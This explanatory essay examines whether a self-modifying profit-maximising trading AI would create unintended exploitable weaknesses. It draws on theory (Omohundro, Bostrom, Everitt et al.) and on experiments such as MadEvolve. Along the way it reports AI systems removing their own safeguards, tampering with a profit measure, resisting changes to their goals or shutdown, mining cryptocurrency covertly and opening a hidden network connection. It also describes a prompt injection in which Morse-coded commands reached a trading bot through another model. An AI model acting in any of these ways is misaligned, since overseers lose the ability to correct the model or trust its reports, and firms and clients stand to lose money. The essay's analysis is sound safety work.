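# Self-modification by profit-maximising AI: would a trading system that rewrites itself leave exploitable weaknesses?

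## What does the scenario claim?

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide what to buy and sell on financial markets and to send the orders. A self-modifying trading system is a program of this kind that can also change whatever determines its later behaviour, such as its code, its written instructions or the learned numbers in its price model. In the scenario, a self-modifying system whose only task is to make as much profit as possible rewrites itself to earn more. Some of the rewrites leave openings that nobody planned and no attacker helped to make, and other people can use them to take the system's money or steer its trades.

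The scenario is a thought experiment that combines several claims into what sounds like one, though each needs its own evidence. The claims are easier to separate when applied to a concrete program.

### An example program

A trading program might have four parts. A forecaster predicts where a price is heading over the next few seconds. Order logic turns the predictions into orders. An authenticity check tests each incoming price message, for instance by verifying a digital signature, and discards any that did not come from the exchange. Position limits cap how much of any one asset the program may hold.

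The program may edit any of its own code, including all four parts. It keeps an edit if the edit raises its score, which is profit in a backtest (a simulation of the trading strategy on past market data).

Suppose one edit removes the authenticity check. The program now handles each price slightly faster, so some orders that used to arrive too late arrive in time. Every price in the backtest is genuine, so removing the check causes no losses there. Simulated profit rises slightly and the edit stays. From then on, anyone who can slip a false price into the program's data feed can get it to buy too high or sell too low. Another edit might double the position limits, because the forecaster was right more often than wrong over the historical period and bigger positions would have earned more. After that, a bad forecast can cost twice as much, including one that a rival has provoked.

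The scenario's details favour its conclusion. A backtest that ignored processing time would not reward dropping the check, and one that included a few forged prices might penalise it heavily. If the exchange's private line already kept forgeries out, the check would be redundant and removing it would create no weakness. Whether the gain in speed outweighs the expected cost of an attack depends on how likely an attack is and on whether the score counts that cost at all.

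### Four claims that can come apart

The scenario asserts that:

1. the system will change itself;
2. the changes will raise its score;
3. some of the changes will leave vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that another party can use to cause loss or gain control;
4. nobody, the system included, need intend those vulnerabilities.

Each of these claims can hold without the others. For example, a system might change itself and get worse. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), a theoretical analysis, concludes that when an agent optimises imperfectly, self-modification can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially, whereas incomplete knowledge alone has no such lasting effect. If this result applies to trading, a program that chooses slightly poor edits could drift further from its goal with each rewrite, which would hurt both its profits and its security.

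A trading system can also improve without modifying itself, when a person edits it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, who had an AI agent trade in a simulated account of $100,000. The agent kept choosing large, safe stocks, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to push it into riskier trades. Once he had tuned it to his liking, it returned about 7% over 30 days, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500, though a month of simulated trading is weak evidence of skill. The article's recurring complaint is poor returns, a more ordinary problem than the one in the scenario.

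A system could also rewrite itself to earn more without creating an exploitable weakness, for example by improving its forecasts. Some changes that harm outsiders could also raise profits without creating one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, mentions pricing agents that tacitly collude to keep prices above the competitive level, and a trading agent that moves market sentiment at other traders' expense. Such behaviour costs outsiders money but gives them no way to exploit the program.

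The closest published example to the scenario is probably in *REALab* (2020), a study of agents that can interfere with the feedback they learn from. An AI runs most of a trading firm with the objective of increasing net profit, and many of the firm's assets are hard to value. The AI subtly modifies the function that computes net profit so that it returns figures that are too high. The firm could catch this by regularly selling everything for cash. If it believed it owned $1 million in assets but could raise only $10, something would plainly be wrong. But selling everything is expensive, so the firm loses a great deal before anyone notices. In this example, the system changes itself, its score rises and the firm suffers badly, but the loss comes from a false score and no third party exploits anything. In the scenario, the score can report profit accurately and still miss the damage.

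A trading system can have exploitable weaknesses without modifying itself. In May 2026 an attacker took at least $170,000 from 14 wallets belonging to Bankr, an AI trading bot, according to *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site The Merkle. The article reports that the attacker hid commands in encodings such as Morse code, which Grok, a separate AI model, decoded into plain text. The weakness was that Bankr's bot accepted Grok's output as a legitimate instruction. Nothing in the article suggests that the bot had edited itself.

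The claim about intent, which is the easiest to misread, is that the program does not aim to create a weakness. The example program may remove its authenticity check deliberately, insofar as a program can do anything deliberately, but it does so to gain speed, and exposure to forged prices is a side effect. This would be true even if a language model inside the program had written a comment noting the danger, because foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it. The claim covers only how the weakness arises, not its later use by someone who sends a false price, which is certainly intentional.

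### Pressure, side effects and vulnerabilities

Optimisation pressure is the tendency of a search to keep whatever raises the score. It requires no plan and very little intelligence. A script could produce it by deleting lines of the trading program at random, running the backtest after each deletion and keeping the deletions that increased simulated profit.

An action is instrumental if the agent values it only as a means to another goal. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) defines an instrumental goal as one that is useful as a subobjective in pursuit of a specified goal. Its example is acquiring money, which would help with a wide range of goals. The trading program is unusual in that money is its final goal. Its instrumental goals would be things like faster data, more computing power, or a rewrite of its own order logic.

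A side effect is a change that nobody requested and the score does not measure. When the program drops its authenticity check, the faster price handling is instrumental and the exposure to forged prices is a side effect. *REALab* raises the general worry in a footnote about an imagined AI that manages an economy by a set of indicators: even a long list is likely to omit important factors, and the AI is likely to ignore and sacrifice them.

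Safeguards are the parts of a system that prevent loss or misuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the word as a synonym for security controls, the measures that protect a system and its information. In trading, it makes sense to include position limits as well, which protect a firm from its own program as much as from outsiders.

"Vulnerability" is less settled, with well over a dozen definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry, including the unhelpfully broad "inability to withstand adversity". In the most common wording, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Because this includes internal controls, a loosened position limit can qualify even if the code around it runs correctly.

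CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws. Its *Vulnerability* page instead defines a vulnerability as something that permits the violation of a security policy, explicit or implicit. The example program has an implicit policy of trading only on genuine prices. CERT/CC's list of causes includes design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment, as well as software defects. If the firm moved its price feed from a private line to the public internet, a program with no authenticity check could become vulnerable without being edited.

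A bug is code that fails to do what its author meant. Many vulnerabilities are bugs, and a few of the NIST definitions don't distinguish the two. The missing check is a vulnerability but not a bug, because the edited program does exactly what the edit was for, so ordinary testing for errors would not find it. An exploit, in CERT/CC's usage, is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which in the example would be the script that injects the forged prices. The vulnerability exists before anyone writes that script, and in the meantime the profit record looks fine.

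Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. The fault behind this payment could count as a vulnerability under several of the definitions that NIST collects, which include weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident. The scenario needs a narrower definition, under which the fault counts only if a stranger could have caused the mistake on purpose.

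### What a system can change about itself

"Rewrites itself" covers very different operations. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, sort them for agents that run on large language models (LLMs). They write the state of an agent at step *t* as

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where M stands for the model's weights, C for the text that conditions it, such as instructions and stored memories, T for its tools, and W for its architecture, including the operators that generate new versions. The agent then changes according to

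θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where τ is the record of what the agent did and observed during the step, and r is the feedback. For the trading program, τ would be a run of orders and prices and r the resulting profit. Everything in the state apart from the weights belongs to what engineers call the harness, the code, tools and instructions around a language model that make it an agent.

The trading program changes its forecaster's weights, the learned numbers inside the model, when it refits the forecaster on trades it has selected itself. Lin and colleagues point out that these changes are hard to undo precisely, whereas a text edit can be reversed by restoring the old wording.

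Instructions shape a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, a trading program that uses a language model might keep a file of trading notes and read it every morning. If the program deleted the instruction to ask a human before placing any unusually large order, its trading would change the next day without any change to its executable code.

Most people picture self-modification as edits to tools and code, such as adding a routine for splitting large orders or removing the authenticity check. Lin and colleagues would class a permission check as part of the architecture, not as a tool, because it governs how the other parts run. But for the example program, it is simpler to treat the check as code like the rest.

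The program could also rewrite its own improvement procedure. It might shorten its backtest from ten years of data to two so that it can try more edits in a day, or drop a rule that every edit must pass a security test. These changes need not affect today's trades, but they alter the standard that every later edit has to meet, which makes this level the most consequential of the four. In the notation above, part of *f* now sits inside θ, so the procedure can change itself. Lin and colleagues conclude that a security guardrail built into the architecture becomes one more thing to optimise.

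Not everyone would count all of this as self-modification. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. A standard learning algorithm follows one such rule throughout, even though its responses change with experience. On this definition, ordinary learning leaves the policy unchanged, so scheduled refitting of the forecaster would not be self-modification. Under the wider usage, which includes any change to the weights, the claim that the system will change itself is true of every program that refits its forecaster on a schedule. The more interesting claim is that the system will edit its own checks and limits.

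Everitt and colleagues also separate changes to an agent's policy from changes to its utility function, the formal statement of its goal. In the scenario, the program's goal remains profit, and only the way it pursues profit changes.

### Choosing to edit, and running an editing loop

An agent that is part of the world it acts on can in principle alter its own workings. Everitt and colleagues focus on the separate question of whether it would want to. In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for winning. The designers expect it to enter only chess moves and give it no tool for editing itself, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that resets its own utility function to the maximum value. The agent finds the bug and uses it because the result scores well.

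Milder forms of self-modification don't require a bug. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests of how well language models reason about themselves, includes a task that requires many messages while a configuration file caps the number the agent may send. The agent can finish only by finding the file and raising the cap. In another task, it must edit a file to cut its own response delay. A trading program could similarly find the setting that limits its orders per minute and raise it. These tests measure whether a model can modify itself when a task demands it, not how often it would do so unprompted.

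In other systems the designers supply the editing machinery from the start. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss, may rewrite any part of its own code at every step, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Practical designs replace the proof with a test. They run a self-improvement loop that repeatedly proposes a change, scores it, and keeps or discards it. Lin and colleagues set three conditions for a self-evolving agent: a fitness signal guides the changes, the changes persist across sessions, and the agent itself decides when and what to modify without human approval at each step. People may still set outer bounds. A forecaster that refits every night on an engineer's schedule would not qualify, because the agent doesn't decide when to change.

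If engineers built a self-modification loop into the system, that explains why it changes itself, and the next question is which changes survive. Without such a loop, the scenario needs another explanation, usually that the system modifies itself as a means to profit.

Mixed cases seem likely. Engineers might build a loop to tune the forecaster and give it write access to the whole code folder, which also contains the position limits. If the loop then edited those limits, it would be making a change the engineers never intended, even though they built the loop themselves.

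### Documented cases

As of early October 2026, no documented case combining all four claims has turned up in news reports or research papers, though several come close.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent from a research group associated with Alibaba. Without instruction, ROME used computing power meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and it opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside address. The researchers attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. The case fits the claim about intent well, and the hidden connection was a security problem. But ROME had no trading task, and the article does not report that it rewrote its own code.

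In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), self-modifying coding agents adopted an insecure habit, but the researchers had deliberately poisoned the benchmark. Bankr lost money to an attacker without any reported self-modification.

The absence of a full case is weak evidence either way. The CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* quotes an April 2026 assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The committee found that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. One firm's program could fail in the way the scenario describes without posing anything close to systemic risk. A firm that lost money through a weakness its own software had created would also have little reason to publish the details.

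## Why would a profit-maximising system change itself?

There is no documented case of a trading system rewriting itself, so the expectation that one would rests mostly on theory. A program's code affects how much money it makes, so a program searching for ways to make more may find that changing its code is one of them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early, influential version of this argument for AI systems in general in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), with more attention to the drawbacks. Both papers discuss hypothetical systems, and neither reports an experiment.

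### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including a drive to improve themselves. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filling out tax returns keeps people out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

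Applied to a trading system, the argument has five premises:

1. The system picks its actions by their expected effect on future profit.
2. Its own code, weights and instructions affect that profit.
3. It can find a change to them and has some way of making it.
4. At least one such change would earn more than it costs, allowing for the chance that it goes wrong.
5. Nothing counteracts the change.

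If all of these premises hold, the system will change itself. Hardly anyone would dispute that code affects profit, but each of the others could be false.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on his paper, bases the case for self-change on how long the benefits last. A good trade earns money once, whereas a more efficient algorithm improves every later trade. This reason applies only if the system values future profit. A system that treats each trade as a separate problem, such as a forecaster that only minimises its error on the next price, has no reason to improve its code for later trades.

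The system must also be able to find the change. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, limits its claim to agents with enough "big-picture savviness" to understand that they have code and that the code matters to their goals. Many trading programs lack this understanding. A program built around a language model that can read its own files plausibly has it, at least in the sense that it can describe what the files do and propose edits.

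Omohundro was pessimistic about preventing self-modification. In the talk he considered blocking a system's access to its own machine code and giving it a kind of revulsion at editing itself. He expected a capable enough system to look for a way round either measure. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit only the new layer. This prediction depends heavily on the system's ability, since an ordinary file permission will stop a program that can't search for a way round it.

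Bostrom claimed that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, including better cognition and better technology. The trading scenario does not need so broad a thesis. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft reply, considers an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should consider it at most 50% likely to make choices that promote its own cognitive enhancement, though the draft does find three ways in which instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices. But a trading firm does not select its program's goal at random. It chooses profit, and whether an edit serves that goal is a matter of calculation.

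### When an edit pays for itself

Suppose an edit costs $50,000 in computing time, testing and missed trades, and then brings in an extra $1,000 a day. It pays for itself in 50 days. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, it brings in $250,000 and nets $200,000.

The result depends on the time horizon and on how long the advantage lasts. A system that counts only the next 30 days would calculate a $20,000 loss from the edit, so it would leave its code unchanged. If rivals copied the improvement after 40 days and wiped out the advantage, the edit would lose $10,000 even over a longer horizon.

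A failed edit can also cost much more than the work that went into it. Omohundro thought many self-modifications would be disastrous by the system's own standards. One might stop the system from working, and another might garble its internal description of its goals, so that it worked against them from then on. He therefore expected such systems to study a change carefully before making it. That study also costs money, which would discourage small edits more than large ones.

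A system can improve itself by removing something. Bostrom noted that an agent may prefer less knowledge and less intelligence when the benefits of having more don't justify the resources required. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The example program's authenticity check is a natural candidate for removal because it takes time on every price.

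Suppose the $50,000 edit removes this check, and a successful forgery would cost the firm $2 million. The edit breaks even if the chance of a successful forgery during the year is 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the edit still nets $100,000 on average. At 20%, the expected loss is $400,000 and the edit leaves the firm $200,000 worse off on average. A program that assigned zero probability to a successful forgery would remove the check in all three cases.

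So the same vulnerability could come from an accurate calculation or a mistaken one. If the chance of attack really is 5%, a firm that cares only about average profit might approve of the removal. Other people might not, particularly if some of the $2 million belonged to clients.

### Would a self-improving system close its own weaknesses?

Part of Omohundro's argument suggests that a self-modifying system would remove exploitable weaknesses rather than leave them. He defined exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit, judged by the system's own values. The simplest exploitable weakness is circular preferences. A trading program that preferred asset A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the asset it started with, minus the fees. Anyone who noticed could repeatedly offer it the same three swaps.

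In the talk, Omohundro argued that competition tends to remove such habits because rivals make them expensive, but that it only removes weaknesses rivals already exploit. A self-improving system that examined its own structure could consider every possible weakness, including those no one had yet found. He expected it to have an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities if this did not cost too much. On this view, self-modification should make a trading system harder to exploit over time.

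Bostrom was more cautious. He argued that an agent has little to lose from somewhat inconsistent beliefs, and saves effort by leaving them alone, if it does not expect to meet a "savvy bookie", someone who arranges bets that the agent will accept and is sure to lose. A trading system meets savvy counterparties every day, so on this point Omohundro's expectation looks better suited to trading than to most other work.

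But the system has to count those counterparties when it evaluates an edit. In a backtest, the recorded prices stay the same whatever the program does, and nobody is looking for its weak spots. A program that learned about exploitation only through its backtest would therefore measure little benefit from removing circular preferences beyond the fees it saved, and none from keeping its authenticity check. Omohundro's optimistic prediction is about a system that reasons about its possible enemies, which a loop that keeps whatever scores well in a backtest does not do. Even a program with perfectly consistent preferences could still act on a forged price, because inconsistent preferences are only one kind of weakness.

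### Pressure on properties the system does not represent

Arbital describes several ways an agent might deliberately modify itself. If an agent wants to make paperclips and its code contains a shutdown procedure, it would by default prefer that the procedure never run, since stopping means fewer paperclips. A trading system might have the same reason to weaken a rule that halts trading after a large loss. If it could not edit its code directly, it might break into the platform it runs on, manipulate its programmers into making the change, or build a separate agent without the rule.

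The entry's most relevant point for the scenario is that a system can change itself without deliberately doing so. If a system optimises an outcome Y, and some internal property X affects how much Y it gets, then optimising Y can also shape X, even if the system has no explicit model of how X affects Y.

For a trading program, Y is profit, and X might be how much the forecaster depends on a single exchange. Suppose prices on one small exchange tend to move a few milliseconds before prices elsewhere. Each time the program refits its forecaster, the version that gives this exchange a little more weight earns slightly more in the backtest, so the program keeps it. After fifty refits, the forecaster follows that exchange closely. The program never measures this dependence, but someone with enough money to move prices on the small exchange can now steer the program's trades everywhere else.

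This version of the argument needs fewer premises than Omohundro's. The program does not have to know that it has code, or look beyond the next refit. It needs only a score that depends on the property and variants that differ in it. Arbital states the point in two sentences, without evidence, but the mechanism is the same one by which breeding animals for one trait changes others. The strength of the effect depends on how closely X and Y are connected. Dependence on the small exchange would stop growing once its prices no longer predicted prices elsewhere.

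### Three kinds of rational agent

The arguments so far are informal. Everitt and colleagues give a mathematical version of one of them, Omohundro's claim that an agent would avoid changing its own goals. In their model, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, for example by placing an order. The other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step, and the agent can always choose to keep the current one.

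An agent values an action by the utility it expects now plus the discounted value of everything that follows. The three agents in the paper differ in how they fill in this formula. In simplified notation:

hedonistic: Q(a) = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

ignorant: Q(a) = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

realistic: Q(a) = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

Q(a) is the value of action *a*, E is the expected value, and V is the value of what comes afterwards. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one it will have after any edit. π is the policy under evaluation, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that the action installs.

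| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | A trading program of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | the policy under evaluation | replaces its profit goal with one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | the policy under evaluation, whatever it installs | may install a damaging edit by accident |
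| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it installs | makes only edits that preserve expected profit |

The hedonistic agent can give itself a utility function that returns 1 in every situation. The value it computes is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can give the agent a higher value. The program could then trade at random, or stop trading, without lowering this value.

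The ignorant agent values every edit equally because its predictions leave out how edits affect its later behaviour, so it has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so. A trading agent would be similar if it modelled prices and orders but not its own code. The example program is different because its backtest shows how each edited version would behave, at least on past data.

The result for the realistic agent supports Omohundro. If the agent's first policy is optimal, then at every later step

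Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where *h* is the history so far. Judged by the original utility function, the action that the modified policy picks is worth exactly as much as the one the original policy would have picked. The proof works one step at a time. Installing a worse policy would lower the value of the action that installs it, so an agent that chooses optimally never takes that action, and the policy it does install is optimal too.

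Everitt and colleagues summarise their theorem by saying that a perfectly rational agent that judges changes by its present goal will not self-modify. This seems to conflict with the claim that a capable system would be eager to improve itself. But the agent in the theorem starts with an optimal policy and loses nothing by taking time to think, so it has nothing to gain from a better forecaster or faster code. Real programs are far from optimal, and delays make them less effective. They acknowledge that some changes would be beneficial, such as those that reduce computation time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that trading systems would leave themselves alone. It still shows that a perfectly rational agent will not make edits that harm its goal, provided it foresees their effects and judges them by that goal.

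This result assumes that the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world do not depend directly on its edits, and that the agent knows how each edit would change its later behaviour. In the model, the agent can make any edit at any time. This overstates what real systems can do, but it strengthens the result, since an agent that behaves well with unlimited options also behaves well with fewer. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so an edited policy may act badly in situations that it should never reach.

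### What the theorem leaves open

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function and assume that it captures what the designers want. They add that safety against self-modification helps little if that function is bad. If the trading program's utility function contains only profit, the theorem's guarantee covers only profit.

The theorem accounts for some vulnerabilities, because theft reduces profit. A realistic agent that correctly estimated the chance of a forgery would keep its authenticity check whenever the check was worth its cost. But losses to clients or other traders do not enter the calculation unless someone includes them in the objective, which is part of the wider problem of incomplete objectives. The agent also relies on its own beliefs. If it thinks forgeries are almost impossible, it will expect almost no loss from removing the check and will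 do so for even a tiny gain in speed.

The theorem also permits any edit that leaves expected utility unchanged. Everitt and colleagues regard these edits as harmless, which they are according to the agent's own utility function. But if a realistic agent were indifferent between a design that is easy for outsiders to take over and one that is hard, it could install either.

The theorem also does not cover changes to what the agent observes. The realistic agent might tamper with the feed that reports its profit, even though it will not replace its profit goal with a constant. Omohundro's talk suggests a partial remedy. A chess robot whose goal is to maximise a counter of its wins can simply increase the counter, but it has no reason to do so if its goal refers to actual victories. A trading firm could similarly define the system's goal by the money the firm has rather than by the figure in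 a database, but someone would still have to measure how much money that is.

Designers who later noticed a gap in the goal might have trouble closing it. A realistic agent has a reason to resist changes to its utility function, because a future self with a different goal would score lower on the current one. If the firm tried to add a penalty for weak input checks, the agent would have an incentive to prevent it. A realistic agent may also edit out exploration, because trying actions that look slightly worse than the best one lowers expected utility. Agents usually need to explore to correct false beliefs, so a trading program that stopped could keep a mistaken view of its rivals for a long time.

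Outside the model, an agent might remove even what its utility function does contain. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. In one, part of the utility function takes a lot of resources to store or process and is unlikely ever to make a difference, so the agent has a reason to delete it. A clause about an event expected once in fifty years might be deleted for this reason. Omohundro mentions the same exception but thinks it is probably not very likely.

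### Proof before rewriting

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite raises its expected utility before making it. This looks like the most careful way possible for a system to modify itself, and more careful than relying on tests, as designs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine do.

Suppose a Gödel machine that trades for profit considered removing its authenticity check. It would first have to prove that removal would raise its expected profit. If its description of the market included the premise that every price message is genuine, the proof would be short, because the check would never change a trade and removing it would make trades faster and more profitable. The proof would be valid, but it would rest on a false premise. If the description instead included a 5% chance of a $2 million forgery, the machine could still prove, using the earlier figures, that removal would raise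 its expected profit. The proof would fail, and the machine would keep the check, only if that chance were above 10%.

A machine that required proof before changing itself would reject many edits that a backtest would accept, including those that did well on past data by luck. Proof guards against errors of reasoning, but it adds nothing to the utility function, so a harm that the function leaves out can never block a rewrite. Proof also doesn't establish that the machine's description of the market is correct, and getting that description right is most of the difficulty in trading.

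### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues requires a perfect optimiser. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak dropped this requirement in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, which uses the same model. They consider an agent whose choices at the start fall short of the best possible expected value by at most a small amount ε. If this agent can modify itself, the value it loses from step *t* onwards can be as large as

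min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is discounting. At the first step, the agent values a loss of size δ at step *t* as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε today can therefore accept an edit that causes a far larger loss later.

Suppose each step is a day, the agent can earn between 0 and 1 unit of utility per day, and γ is 0.99. The most it can expect from any day onwards is then 100 units. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.12 units on day 250 and 1.5 units on day 500, and by day 918 the agent could lose all 100. More short-sighted agents can deteriorate sooner. If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10 units, and all of it is at risk by day 67.

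Tětek and colleagues also examine perfect optimisers with slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. Their possible loss does not grow over time, and the ability to self-modify does not increase it. With an error ε of 0.01 in the utility function and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound on the loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 units out of 100, on every day. This is much larger than the poor optimiser's loss in the first year but much smaller after three years.

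These are worst cases, and the authors say that not every such agent would do so badly. The agent in the model can edit anything at any time and no human corrects it, but a firm that reviewed its program every month would interrupt the decline. The model also limits the size of each error but gives no probability for large errors. The theorem measures lost utility, and an exploitable weakness is only one possible cause of that loss.

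The reassuring result about wrong beliefs may not apply to this scenario either. It compares a self-modifying agent with one that cannot modify itself but chooses every action according to the same mistaken beliefs. If both believe that forged prices don't exist, both will trade on them. In the example program, however, an engineer who knew about forgeries wrote the authenticity check. If the program couldn't edit its code, it would keep the check whatever it believed. Self-modification lets the program act on its mistaken belief and remove the check, so here it can make things much worse even if the program optimises perfectly.

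### Systems that edit because people ask them to

A sceptic could accept this theory and still object that it explains very little about existing software. Today's systems edit themselves because someone has told them to. Anthropic, for instance, reported in June 2026 that its language model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. If some of that code helps to build later versions of Claude, writing it is self-modification in a loose sense. But the company assigned Claude the work, so the figure is not evidence that Claude would have started on its own.

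The objection attributes the instrumental reasoning to the firm rather than the program, and it is largely right about why self-modification happens now. A manager who sees that a $50,000 edit nets $200,000 in a year has the same reason to commission it as the program would have to make it, and a reason to automate the process if there are many such edits to find. Competition between firms strengthens that reason. This is enough to establish that trading systems will change themselves, without any assumption about what the systems want or understand.

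Arbital's point about unmodelled properties still applies when an engineer commissions the change. An engineer may ask for a more profitable forecaster without asking for one that depends on a single small exchange. The search that follows can produce a forecaster with both properties, because it selects versions by their score.

The instrumental argument in its original form is still needed to explain edits that go beyond the request, as when a loop meant to tune the forecaster also changes the position limits. Evidence that systems make such edits is thin. Neither ROME's unprompted cryptocurrency mining nor the MISR tests of ability show it. In a more direct test, researchers would give an agent a trading goal and write access to its own code, without mentioning editing, and count how often it edited its safeguards. They would also need to run the agent with edits that brought no profit,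 because if it made them just as often, profit would not be the reason.

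## How do trading systems rewrite themselves today, and what openings could that leave?

Researchers have built software that rewrites trading strategies automatically, though usually one program does the rewriting and another does the trading. In four systems from 2026 (MadEvolve, AlgoEvolve, EvoQuant and EvolveTrade), a language model proposes changes to a strategy or to a trading agent's instructions, and simulated trading results guide the next step. None of the four faced a real opponent in the published experiments, so the only way to look for openings is to examine how the systems work.

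### How MadEvolve edits a strategy

In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) used a general tool for improving algorithms on a Bitcoin trading strategy. The simple starting strategy uses a linear model to forecast the price over the next few minutes, turns the forecast into a target position, and places a limit order once a minute to move towards that target. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price that waits for another trader to accept it.

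The tool then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier versions, usually a high scorer but sometimes a less explored one.
2. It collects a few other versions as inspiration, including the best so far and some with a different structure.
3. It sends this code and the parent's results to a language model, which returns either a small edit or a complete rewrite.
4. It runs a backtest of the new version on prices from 2024.
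5. It stores the new version and its score in the database, where it may later become a parent.

The database sorts versions by code length and by how unusual they are, and keeps the best in each category so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design. The best strategy from the broadest run descended from the starting strategy in 23 steps, and four language models contributed to it. A strange change made early in such a line can survive to the end if the backtest doesn't penalise it.

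The language model may edit only the parts of the code that the researchers mark. The simulator, the price data and the calculation of profit stay fixed, so a new version can't raise its score by changing that calculation, as the imagined trading AI in *REALab* did. In the simplified code that Kvasiuk and colleagues publish, the model also can't edit the $100,000 cap on each order, but it can edit the rules that apply the overall position limit and that shrink positions when price data are out of date.

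The score is simulated profit in 2024 after fees, minus an estimate of how far the strategy's own orders would have pushed the price against it. Kvasiuk and colleagues preferred this to the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by how much returns vary, because a strategy can inflate its Sharpe ratio by trading only when it is most confident. The score does not measure security. One run evaluated 990 versions in 14.6 hours, or about one every 53 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read each version before it can be used to produce new ones.

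### What the edits achieved

For comparison, Kvasiuk and colleagues gave the same starting strategy to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without MadEvolve's database of competing versions. At each of 200 iterations, the agent received the best code so far and earlier ideas with their scores. It rewrote the part that sets the target position, the part that places the order, or both. A script kept the change if the score improved. Thirty of the 200 proposals failed because of errors or timeouts. The score rose from $82,615 to $583,783, helped by a rule that bets disproportionately on strong forecasts.

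This result was sensitive to the prompt. In another run with the same number of iterations and a slightly reworded prompt, the score rose by only 48.8%, compared with 607% in the main run.

Neither search used prices from 2025 to select strategies, so Kvasiuk and colleagues could use that year to check whether the gains carried over.

| Version | Profit, 2024 | Profit, Jan–Oct 2025 | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 |
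|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | $83,000 | $47,000 | 4.81 | 3.82 |
| MadEvolve: target position only | $533,000 | $271,000 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| MadEvolve: order placement only | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 6.49 | 5.12 |
| MadEvolve: both parts | $973,000 | $473,000 | 6.51 | 5.11 |
| MadEvolve: both parts and the forecaster's inputs | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 8.85 | 5.65 |
| Claude Code: both parts | $584,000 | $340,000 | 4.91 | 3.54 |

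Every edited version earned far more than the starting strategy in 2025, but some of the gain came from trading larger amounts. The version with new order placement traded about 20 times as much as the original in 2024. Kvasiuk and colleagues estimated what the starting strategy would have earned if it had scaled up its trades to match each MadEvolve version. The edited versions still earned between 1.2 and 2.9 times that amount on the 2025 data.

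Claude Code's version made more money than the starting strategy mostly by taking more risk. Its Sharpe ratio in 2025 was lower, and its largest fall from a peak was about $79,000, compared with $8,200 for the starting strategy.

### Could the gains be luck?

A loop that tries a thousand strategies will find some that did well by chance. The expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution is at most √(2 ln *N*), so the best of 1,000 worthless strategies could be expected to score up to about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. Selecting a strategy because it fits accidents of the historical period is called backtest overfitting, and it is a serious problem for any system that uses backtests to decide how to edit itself.

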